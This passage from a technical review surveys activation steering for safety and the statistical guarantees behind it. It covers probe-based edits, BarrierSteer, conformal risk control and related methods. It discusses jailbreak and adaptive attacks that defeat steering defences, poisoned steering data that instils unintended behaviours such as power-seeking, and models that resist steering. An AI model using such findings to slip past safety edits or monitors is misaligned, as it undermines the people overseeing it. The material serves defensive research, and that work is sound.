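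The fresh set is also valid for only one test. If an engineer sees a failure, adjusts the edit and tests it again on the same cases, those cases have become calibration data. The same problem arises if someone tests many edits and reports one that passes. With 20 unacceptable edits and independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping the overall chance below 5% means allowing each edit only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which raises the number of cases needed to certify a 5% failure rate from 59 to 117.

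### Corrupted examples

The training examples determine how good an edit is, even when a fresh test measures how often it fails. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted such examples. They steered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters towards six behaviours, such as power-seeking and preferring immediate rewards. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs of examples to compute a difference of means and 200 for testing, and they repeated each experiment three times.

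Replacing up to 40% of the examples with random strings had little effect on most behaviours. The steering vector became shorter but kept its direction. Swapping the labels did noticeable harm once it affected more than about 20% of pairs. Much of this harm comes from the vector getting shorter. Each swapped pair cancels a correct one, so swapping a share f of the pairs multiplies the vector's expected length by 1 − 2f, which leaves 60% of the length when f is 20% and 20% when f is 40%. Retuning the strength of the edit can make up for most of the loss.

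Adding examples of a different behaviour to the data did the most damage, because they changed the vector's direction. In many cases the edited model also started to show the added behaviour. Anderson and colleagues warn that this could go unnoticed, since moderate amounts of such data hardly change the behaviour the engineer is measuring.

As a defence, they replaced the ordinary mean with an estimate by Lee and Valiant that gives less weight to points far from the centre. With up to 30% random text in the data, it matched the results on clean data, and it removed most of the harm from swapped labels. It was unreliable when the added behaviour resembled the intended one. In one test, with wealth-seeking as the target and power-seeking examples added, it moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Several other robust estimates barely helped, and some found no outliers. Using about 8,000 training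 examples instead of 800 reduced the variation between runs but did not remove the harm.

Robust estimates are risky for certificates because they treat unusual examples as errors. In the earlier example, 1% of flagged prompts score 51. The one-dimensional edit with Γ = 15, computed from all the prompts, works on scores up to about 78, so it covers this group. An estimate that ignored the group would put the mean and standard deviation near 1, and the edit would work only on scores up to 16. If those prompts come from real users of a rare language, the robust edit fails on all of them. A sensible compromise is to use robust estimates for the steering direction but keep every example when measuring the failure rate.

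### Inconsistent examples

Correct labels do not ensure a reliable direction either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour, using 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts for each. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

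Steering tended to work on datasets where the difference between the two training activations in each pair pointed in a similar direction across pairs, and where the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the steering vector. These are correlations across 36 datasets, but an engineer can compute both properties before building an edit.

Braun trained vectors on seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, sample answers and a filled-in answer, and they worked about equally well on average. But their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Certificates based on two such formats would describe very different activations, even if the edited models gave equally good answers.

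A steering vector also stops changing much with added data long before it steers reliably. With 150 pairs, most vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. The similarity is somewhat inflated because the 150 pairs were among the 500. Still, sampling error seems to explain little of the steering in the wrong direction, so more data of the same kind would not fix it.

### Broad and narrow calibration sets

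The smallest possible calibration set is a single example. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, some vectors fitted to one example worked on many other inputs, but the results varied widely with the example chosen. A single example can be enough to produce an edit, but it can't certify one because it gives no information about how activations vary.

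Beyond that extreme, the variety of the examples seems to matter more than their number. When Su and colleagues increased their training sets from 100 to 1,000 questions from the same sources, average accuracy across six tasks fell from 50.0% to 49.1% on Qwen3-0.6B and rose from 68.8% to 70.2% on Qwen3-8B.

More varied calibration data can lower the failure rate, as the running example shows. Suppose flagged scores average 1 in English and 2 in Korean, both with exponential distributions. With Γ = 4.36, an edit calibrated on English alone fails on 6.9% of flagged Korean activations. If the calibration set is half English and half Korean, the failure rate drops to 1.3% for Korean and 0.02% for English. The drawback for English is a slightly larger edit. With σ₀ = 0.8, the average English score moves to −3.7 instead of −3.5.

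This works because one probe direction suits both languages in the example. If the two needed different directions, the pooled vector would be a compromise that might suit neither, much like the vectors that Anderson and colleagues computed from a mixture of behaviours. Braun's measure of agreement between pairs is one way to check for this before pooling. When agreement is poor, separate edits for each group are safer, if the system can tell which group a prompt belongs to.

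With a broad calibration set, the overall failure rate can also be much lower than the rate for one group. With the Gaussian factor of 1.645 and the same mixed set, the edit fails on 6.8% of activations overall but on 12% of the Korean ones. The problem is worse for small groups. If Korean made up only 5% of the calibration data, the edit could fail on every Korean activation and still meet a 5% tolerance overall.

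An engineer who wants a guarantee for each language has to test each one separately. Testing 59 fresh answers in a language is enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%, if none of them fail. For 20 languages, that is 1,180 answers. To have 95% confidence in all 20 results together, the engineer would need 117 answers per language, or 2,340 in total, again with no failures.

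## From a certified activation to the model's output

Suppose tests on fresh answers show that an edit nearly always brings the probe score below zero. Users see only the text, and a negative score does not guarantee a good answer. The probes must flag the activations of an answer that is going wrong, and each edit must move its activation across the boundary. The remaining layers must then turn the edited activations into different word probabilities, and the words the model picks must form a truthful or harmless answer.

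### Three sources of bad answers

Let B mean that the final answer is bad, F that the detector flagged it, and C that every edit brought its probe score below zero. Every bad answer belongs to exactly one of three groups:

P(B) = P(B, not F) + P(B, F, not C) + P(B, F, C)

Dropping B from the middle term can only make it larger, so

P(B) ≤ P(B, not F) + P(F, not C) + P(B, F, C)

The three terms on the right are *missed harm*, *failed edits* and *harm despite crossing*. A chance constraint limits only failed edits. Harm despite crossing covers bad answers that the edit didn't repair and good answers that became bad because a false alarm triggered an unnecessary edit.

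### Failed edits across heads and tokens

At Γ = 15, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a head's edit fails at a given token to 0.44%. Summed over a layer's 32 heads, this gives at most a 14.2% chance that any edit fails, however the failures are related. If the failures were independent, the bound would only drop to 13.2%.

A single failed edit may not matter much, because on Llama-7B RADIANT treats a layer as undesirable only when at least 11 heads flag their activations. Heads that raised no flag already score below zero, so the edited layer can be flagged again only if 11 or more edits fail. The average number of failures per token is at most 0.142, so by Markov's inequality the probability of 11 or more failures is at most 0.142/11, or about 1.3%. If failures were independent, the probability would be about 10⁻¹⁸. But the heads in a layer all take the same vector as input,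 so one unusual prompt could make many edits fail at once, and 1.3% is the safer figure.

These limits apply to one token. If the edit runs at every token, the 14.2% limits sum to more than 100% by the eighth token, and the 1.3% limits do so by the 78th. A 95% guarantee that no edit fails in a 100-token answer must cover 3,200 edits, so each can have at most a 0.0016% chance of failing. That requires Γ ≈ 4.2 under the Gaussian formula and about 253 without it.

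The sum also assumes that the activations at every token follow the calibration distribution, but earlier edits can shift them away from it by changing the words the model has written so far.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, avoid both problems by calculating a new edit for every token and every controlled layer. Their linear probe, with weights W, estimates the probability that an activation x is undesirable. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit p, they add

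( ln(p/(1 − p)) − Wᵀx ) W / ‖W‖²

This is the shortest move that brings the estimate down to exactly p. It works for every activation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a distribution, a tolerance or a sum over tokens. The bound no longer has a term for failed edits, but the other two terms remain. The probes classified about 90% of examples correctly for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. Cheng and Amo Alonso hypothesize that the text will follow the activations, and they test this by experiment. They note that a guarantee about the text would need rigid assumptions.

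### RADIANT's two sweeps

Nguyen and colleagues varied the safety factor Γ on Llama-7B and kept everything else fixed. If truthfulness depended only on crossing the boundary, RADIANT's answers would be about equally truthful at every Γ. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit.

| Γ | Crossing rate guaranteed for any shape | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Divergence |
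|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 22.2% | 95.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 96.2% | 28.4% | 92.0% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 36.1% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 44.5% | 90.8% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 43.5% | 84.2% | 0.18 |

Under the Gaussian formula, the crossing rate is at least 99.99997% in every row. Even without that formula, at most 1.2 of the 32 heads fail on average at Γ = 5, and at most 0.14 at Γ = 15. Nearly all edits cross the boundary throughout the sweep, yet the share of truthful answers rises by 16 points between Γ = 5 and Γ = 15. Most of that gain must come from how far activations move past the boundary, but the certificate treats scores of −0.01 and −10 the same. Truthfulness does not rise further between Γ = 15 and Γ = 20.

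Nguyen and colleagues also varied α, the weight on missed false answers in the probe's training. The error rates are averages over all the probes.

| α | False answers missed | True answers flagged | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 32% | 26.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 67% | 32.0% | 91.0% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 76% | 39.5% | 91.9% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 78% | 44.5% | 90.8% |
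| 3.0 | 0% | 97% | 38.9% | 87.9% |

The same paper elsewhere gives a miss rate of 2.3% for Llama-7B, so it is safer to read the fourth row as near zero than as zero. Raising α almost eliminates missed harm, but only because the probes flag most of the true answers too. At α = 3 they flag nearly everything, and truthfulness drops by more than five points. But the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of detection, because α also changes which activations determine the edit.

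These figures allow a rough estimate of harm despite crossing. At the usual settings, 55.5% of Llama-7B's answers are untruthful. Missed harm accounts for about 2.3% at most and failed edits at the last token for 14.2%, so at least 39% of all answers are untruthful even though every edit at that token crossed. This estimate assumes that error rates measured on prewritten answers also hold for the model's own text, and that the layer's vote misses no more than an average probe. If the 2.3% and 14.2% were both twice as large, harm despite crossing would still account for at least 22% of all answers.

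A weaker version of the same pattern appears in RADIANT's toxicity test on GPT-2 Large, again with Γ = 15. The rate of toxic completions fell from 25% to 9%, still far above the nominal failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

### Detecting directions and controlling directions

One likely reason is that the direction that best reveals a property isn't always the one that best changes it. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that shifting activations along the probe's weights helped much less than shifting them along the difference between means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best directions for revealing and changing truthfulness and sentiment differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between means.

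The size of the mismatch depends on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best controls it. The angle was close to 0° for the format of an answer, but about 83° for hallucination, which here means inventing facts about things that don't exist. At 83°, moving an activation by one unit along the detecting direction moves it by only 0.12 units along the controlling one, so an edit could cross the probe's boundary by a wide margin and barely affect the behaviour.

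Steering success also varies between models with similar probe accuracy. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports a steering success rate of 65.3% for a Qwen model with a perfect probe, and 94.4% for adding empathy in Dolphin, another open model, with an almost perfect probe.

Activation capping allows a direct comparison of two directions under the same kind of guarantee. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which keeps activations within a safe range along an "Assistant Axis" running from other personas to the model's default one. As in LiSeCo, the limit holds by construction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also capped Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along the direction in which role-playing personas vary most. This was less effective than capping along the Assistant Axis at reducing harmful responses to jailbreaks, which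 are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Steering can also replace a wrong answer with no answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" made the model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on errors it was unsure about, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident errors. The steering rarely produced the correct answer. TruthfulQA counts declining as truthful, but declining can explain only a small part of RADIANT's gain at Γ = 15, since truthfulness rose by 22 points and informativeness fell by less than five.

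### A near-perfect probe that corrected few errors

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a very accurate probe helps correct a model's mistakes. Qwen 2.5 7B was given 400 medical cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patient messages. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases described a hazard. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's replies identified only 65 of the 144 hazards.

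Basu and colleagues then steered the model with its mean activation on hazards it had identified minus its mean activation on hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made 4 of the 65 correct replies wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses and made 5 correct replies wrong, while a random direction corrected 7 and made 7 wrong.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to high values corrected no misses and made no correct replies wrong. Random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too weak.

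The contrast between 98% and 45% overstates the gap. The 98% measures ranking and the 45% measures detection, so they aren't directly comparable. The keyword search used to score the replies also missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9%.

Basu and colleagues didn't record how many edited activations crossed the probe's boundary, and their steering direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases. Some of the 60 remaining misses may therefore be failed edits. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to alert a human reviewer, which wouldn't depend on an edit working.

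### Models that recover from steering

An edit can also change an answer at first and then lose its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations while pushing every generated token's activation towards an unrelated topic. They set the strength of the push so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

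In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. Of its 4,877 steered answers, 7.4% contained such a restart and 3.8% improved as a result. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and none of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

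Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of an answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. On-topic text accounts for only about half of the steered model's recovery after a correction. Its continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction.

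Resistance like this would add to harm despite crossing, because the text returns to what the edit was meant to suppress while the edit stays active. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering. The 3.8% isn't an estimate for RADIANT, though, because they didn't test edits to attention heads, probe-based edits, or safety-related steering, and a sudden change of topic is probably easier to notice than a shift towards truthfulness. Their count also leaves out any recovery the model doesn't announce.

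### Activations that no prompt can produce

A probe is trained on activations from ordinary text, but an intervention makes the model's later layers process edited ones. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as a steered model.

Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the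 distance isn't zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that a steered activation matches a natural one for any pair is also zero.

The proof assumes random initial weights and relies on earlier work showing that ordinary training doesn't create exact matches. It covers steering vectors computed as a difference between means. Someone could design a vector that makes the steered activation match a natural one at one token, but the two would differ at the next token.

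In tests on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, a search algorithm recovered the prompt from natural activations every time but failed at the first token with steered activations. When Mishra and colleagues instead chose the nearest natural token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so even an edit too small to affect any word would produce an activation that no prompt can match. The distance between edited and natural activations is what matters for a certificate. Mishra and colleagues do not settle how large it is, although the distances in their tests were large. Still, the result means that the link between a negative probe score and a good answer comes entirely from activations unlike the ones an edit creates. Whether the link still holds after an edit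 has to be tested on the edited model's text.

### BarrierSteer

Control engineers have another way to keep a system within safe limits. A control barrier function b(h) assigns a number to every state h and is zero or more when the state is safe. The controller must satisfy

db/dt ≥ −βb

where β is a positive constant. A system that starts safe may approach the boundary, but b can't fall faster than b(0)e^(−βt), so it never becomes negative. If the system starts in an unsafe state, the same condition makes the violation shrink exponentially.

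Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply this to text generation by treating a layer's activations at successive tokens as the path of a moving system. The model's natural step is v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. They replace it with the closest step u that satisfies

∇b(hₜ)ᵀu + βb(hₜ) ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the direction in which b increases fastest. If v already satisfies the condition, Tran and colleagues leave it unchanged. Otherwise, they add just enough of ∇b to v to satisfy it. With a linear barrier, the correction always runs along the probe's weights, but they learn b with a five-layer neural network, so the boundary can curve and the correction's direction can vary. They can also combine barriers for several kinds of harm into one smooth function that is positive only if every barrier is positive.

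They prove that each corrected step satisfies the condition for the combined barrier. To conclude that activations stay in the safe set, or move towards it, they also assume that the barrier is smooth and that the difference between two successive activations is a good local model of how activations evolve. The second assumption is more doubtful, because activations jump from one token to the next instead of moving continuously. The guarantee is also modest for activations that start out unsafe. The main tests used β = 0.01, so a violation has to shrink by only about 1% per token and could take 69 tokens to halve.

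The theorem takes the learned boundary as given. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the barrier capturing the intended safety property. They also state that it applies to activations and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for text. Their training labels make errors likely because they mark every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including any harmless opening words.

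The figures measure how often attacks produced harmful text. The standard figures are averages over nine attack methods that also supplied training data, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Standard, no edit | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no edit | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
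| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The results on standard attacks are excellent. The same theorem applies to the adaptive attack, where the success rate ranges from 1.6% to 53%, so an engineer can learn little from the theorem about how much harmful text to expect. On Gemma, the rate also had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs.

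The quality of the boundary also affects the model's output. In a separate test on Qwen2-1.5B, the unedited model produced harmful text in 22.8% of cases. BarrierSteer with neural barriers reduced this to 0.9%, while linear probes trained on the same data and combined by the same rule reduced it to 2.9%.

A stronger correction helped against the adaptive attack but made the model less useful. Raising β from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 37.8%.

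### Probes tied to behaviour

Defenders of activation certificates can reply that these failures come from probes trained only to detect. If a probe is restricted to directions that affect the output, crossing its boundary should be more meaningful. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view.

They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. For a small edit v, this probability changes by approximately

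σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a change in the activation into changes in the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity (how much the edit affects the output), responsiveness (how much the context allows the concept's probability to change) and alignment (whether the edit favours tokens that express the concept).

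In tests on 16,000 passages of web text, with four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced an edit's effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so an edit meant to promote a concept suppressed it. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. That may help explain why steering towards "unknown" hardly affected confident errors.

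Shafran and Geva build a *causal probe* by finding the 128 directions that most affect the output, averaged over many examples, and training the probe within them. The causal probe improved the median steering score over an ordinary probe by 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma, but detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. An engineer could use a causal probe's weights as θ in RADIANT's chance constraint without changing the rest of the program.

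In terms of the bound, this should reduce harm despite crossing, but detection errors rise from 6.2% to 9.6%. Causal probes also often steered only about as well as the difference between means, and they were tested on concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, not harm. A direction that worked best in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, so a single fixed direction may still fail on many prompts.

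*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a variable from activations and then steering it is a stricter test than doing either alone. A test for certificates would also have to separate the three terms. An engineer could edit the same prompts with an ordinary probe and a causal probe, using LiSeCo's rule to move every flagged activation across the probe's boundary, so that no edits fail. For each probe, the engineer would separately count the bad answers it missed and those it flagged and edited. If the causal probe narrows the gap between activation and output, fewer of its edited answers should be bad, including in contexts that weren't used to build it. A random edit of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from simply disturbing the model.

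A sweep over Γ would also test whether crossing a causal probe's boundary is what changes the answer. If so, most of the improvement in truthfulness should come while the crossing rate is still rising, and pushing activations further should add little. With RADIANT's ordinary probes, by contrast, truthfulness kept rising long after almost every edited activation had crossed the boundary.

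## Guarantees calibrated on outputs instead of activations

An engineer can avoid the gap between activations and text by treating the edited model as a black box. A judge, either a person or another model, labels a sample of its answers as good or bad. The engineer then picks a setting, such as the strength of the edit, for which the labels show an acceptably low failure rate. The guarantee applies to bad answers whether the harm was missed, the edit failed, or the edit moved the activation into the safe region but the answer was still harmful.

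### Conformal risk control

Suppose a system withholds any answer that an automatic checker scores above a threshold, so that a lower threshold is stricter. The loss for an answer is 1 if the answer is bad and the system releases it, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the threshold from n labelled answers. Take the least strict setting for which

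(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ γ

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here, and γ is the tolerance. With 99 answers and a tolerance of 10%, the system may release at most nine bad ones. If five thresholds, from loosest to strictest, release 14, 9, 5, 3 and 0 bad answers, the engineer chooses the second.

The rule guarantees that the expected loss on the next answer is at most γ. If the engineer could also see the loss of the 100th answer, they could choose the least strict threshold with an average loss of at most 10% over all 100. If the answers are exchangeable, the 100th is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 10%. The real rule adds the largest possible loss, B, in place of the 100th answer's unseen loss, so it gives a threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the 10% limit still holds.

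This limit applies to the failure rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, as well as over the next answer. Suppose the threshold can vary continuously and well over 10% of the unfiltered answers are bad. With 99 calibration answers, about 46% of calibration sets then lead to a threshold with a true failure rate above 10%, and about 6% lead to a rate above 15%. The average stays within the limit because other sets lead to lower rates, but this gives little assurance to an engineer who has one calibration set and will use the resulting threshold for a year.

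### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for the calibration set in hand. For each candidate setting, the engineer tests the hypothesis that the failure rate exceeds γ. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the rate were exactly γ. The engineer accepts the setting if the p-value is small enough.

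As with repeated tests on fresh cases, trying many settings raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error δ among the settings, so with δ = 10%, each of the five thresholds must pass at 2%. Fixed-sequence testing orders the settings before anyone looks at the calibration data, usually with the safest first, then tests each at the full 10% and stops at the first failure.

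| Threshold | Bad answers released, out of 99 | p-value for a 10% limit | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0 | 0.003% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Strict | 3 | 0.8% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | 5 | 6.1% | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Loose | 9 | 46% | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Loosest | 14 | 93% | Reject | Not tested | Reject |

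These p-values are exact binomial probabilities, which work for losses of 0 or 1. A simpler formula in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) covers any loss between 0 and 1 but is much weaker here. It gives a p-value of 14% even for zero failures in 99, which would rule out every threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every accepted setting has a true failure rate of at most γ. The engineer can therefore choose among the accepted settings by any other measure, such as how informative the answers are, and can compute that measure on the same data. The method assumes independent samples from one distribution. It sometimes accepts no setting.

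### Why steering strength doesn't fit

The proof of conformal risk control requires a monotone loss, meaning that a more cautious setting never makes any answer worse. Withholding more answers meets this requirement, but steering harder does not. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual problem that too little steering fails to change behaviour and too much degrades performance. RADIANT's score on Llama-7B, for instance, peaked at Γ = 15 and was lower at Γ = 20.

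Monotonicity also has to hold for each answer separately, so a steadily improving average isn't enough. In the medical hazard study, the strongest steering made four correct replies wrong, each of which violates the assumption. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) refines the method but still assumes monotone losses.

Without that assumption, the rule can fail badly. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 unrelated edits, each with a true failure rate of 20%. Each edit has a 0.27% chance of producing nine or fewer failures in 99 answers, but the chance that at least one does so is 93%. By following the rule, the engineer would then approve an edit that fails twice as often as the tolerance allows. Neighbouring steering strengths behave much more alike than unrelated edits, so the problem is usually milder, but the standard proof does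 not bound how severe it can be.

One fix is to make the loss monotone by counting an answer as a failure at a given setting if it fails there or at any more cautious setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this is useful only if the loss is already nearly monotone. In RADIANT's sweep, 56.5% of answers were untruthful at Γ = 20, so at least 56.5% would also count as failures at every smaller Γ.

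*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) avoids tuning the intervention strength by limiting each step to the distance between the current activation and the nearer of two averages, one for requests the model accepts and one for requests it refuses. This keeps activations near the training data, but it doesn't limit the failure rate.

A simpler solution is to fix the steering strength in advance and calibrate only how readily the system withholds the edited answers. This makes the loss monotone again, but the system refuses more often.

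### Guarantees without monotonicity

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability. Suppose an algorithm uses n answers to choose a setting, and a reference algorithm uses the same n answers plus the next one. The algorithm's leave-one-out loss is its average loss over the n + 1 answers when it chooses the setting for each using the other n. The algorithm is β-stable if this loss exceeds the reference algorithm's average loss on the same answers by at most β. A β-stable algorithm has an expected loss of at most γ if the reference algorithm's expected loss is at most γ − β. For monotone losses β is zero, which recovers the original guarantee.

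β is hard to find. For independent samples and a grid of settings that includes one with zero loss, Angelopoulos proves a general limit on how far the expected loss can exceed the target. With 11 settings, this limit is 13 percentage points for 250 answers, 6.7 for 1,000 and 2.3 for 10,000. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% from 1,000 answers, an engineer would have to set the target at about 3%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also concludes that monotonicity isn't essential on a grid if the calibration set is large enough relative to the number of settings.

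The penalty is much smaller for smooth losses. For 1,000 answers it is 0.3 points if no single answer's loss can change more than three times as fast as the average loss changes at the point where the average crosses the target. The average must also cross the target clearly and stay well above it at every lower strength, but it may rise again at higher strengths, as it does with steering. A label of "good" or "bad" jumps from one value to the other, so the engineer would need a graded loss, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

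Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data. The estimate was 0.006 for an image classifier that could abstain and below 0.0001 for limiting false detections of tumours. Learn-then-Test was more conservative in both experiments. These estimates suggest that the general limits are far too pessimistic for well-behaved problems, but no one has yet proved that the resampling estimate is valid.

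Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the safest setting and move towards riskier ones, stopping before the measured risk first exceeds the limit. Their guarantee includes a penalty that depends on smoothness and stability. On medical questions, they removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among the rest. Their method met the limit at every level tested and kept at least as many true claims as Learn-then-Test or forcing the loss to be monotone.

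They also propose a version for choosing between models, which limits how much more likely any response can be under a new model than under a trusted older one. The smoothness condition then applies to the models' probabilities, which an engineer can check. But the older model must already meet the risk limit, and a model that needs steering to be safe rarely does.

### MERA: steer only if it helps

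Hedström and colleagues avoid the monotonicity problem by testing each candidate threshold directly, much as Learn-then-Test does. Their method, MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), tries ten thresholds for the predicted error, steers at every layer and token, and leaves the model unsteered if no threshold passes. With probability at least 99% over the draw of the calibration set, any threshold it adopts raises the true accuracy.

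A threshold passes if accuracy on the calibration set rises by more than

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

With K = 10 thresholds, N = 250 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 12.3 percentage points. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality for scores between 0 and 1, but the change in accuracy on one example can be −1, 0 or 1. This wider range doubles the required margin to about 25 points.

A paired test would need a much smaller gain. If steering corrects ten of 250 answers and spoils none, the gain is only 4 points. A useless edit would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such a one-sided result, which is just below the 0.1% allowed for each of ten thresholds.

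Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five classification and multiple-choice tasks and read each model's answer in two ways. MERA improved accuracy in 24 of the 60 combinations, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it slightly in 2. Using a logistic probe's weights as a fixed steering vector reduced accuracy to zero in six combinations. With calibrated thresholds, the same direction never lowered accuracy but raised it in only six combinations.

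The results don't fully match the stated rule. Accuracy on financial sentiment rose by 2 points for a Gemma model that already scored 90%, so it could hardly have risen by 12 points on the calibration set. A second table also lists a 4-point loss for a combination that the main table shows as unchanged.

Some of the largest gains may also reflect a change in the model's default answer. In the yes/no task, 67.5% of the correct answers are "no", so a model that always said "no" would score 67.5%. When Hedström and colleagues read the answer from the prompt's last token, the six models scored between 33% and 64% before steering and between 66% and 69% after it. Similarly, three models rose to about 89% on a spam detection dataset in which one label accounts for 86% of examples. A guarantee of higher accuracy would hold even if steering had only changed the default answer, so an engineer who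 wants better judgement should certify a measure that a constant answer can't improve. Hedström and colleagues suggest trying the F1 score on unbalanced tasks.

### Value-filtered decoding: limiting unnecessary interventions

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) restricts which tokens a model can choose and leaves its activations unchanged. The paper defines the value V of the text so far as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the original model writes the rest. At each step, the method excludes any token that would bring V below a limit c.

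An intervention is unnecessary if the original model's answer would have ended safely anyway. If every prompt has the same probability p of a safe answer, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

( c / (1 − c) ) · ( (1 − p) / p )

For p = 90%, this is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the ratio (1 − V)/V as the model writes. Among answers that end safely, the average of this ratio doesn't grow from one token to the next, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever rises far above its starting value.

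This limits false alarms. RADIANT has no such limit, even though its probes flag most true answers. The limit does not cover harm, because a filter that never intervened would also satisfy it.

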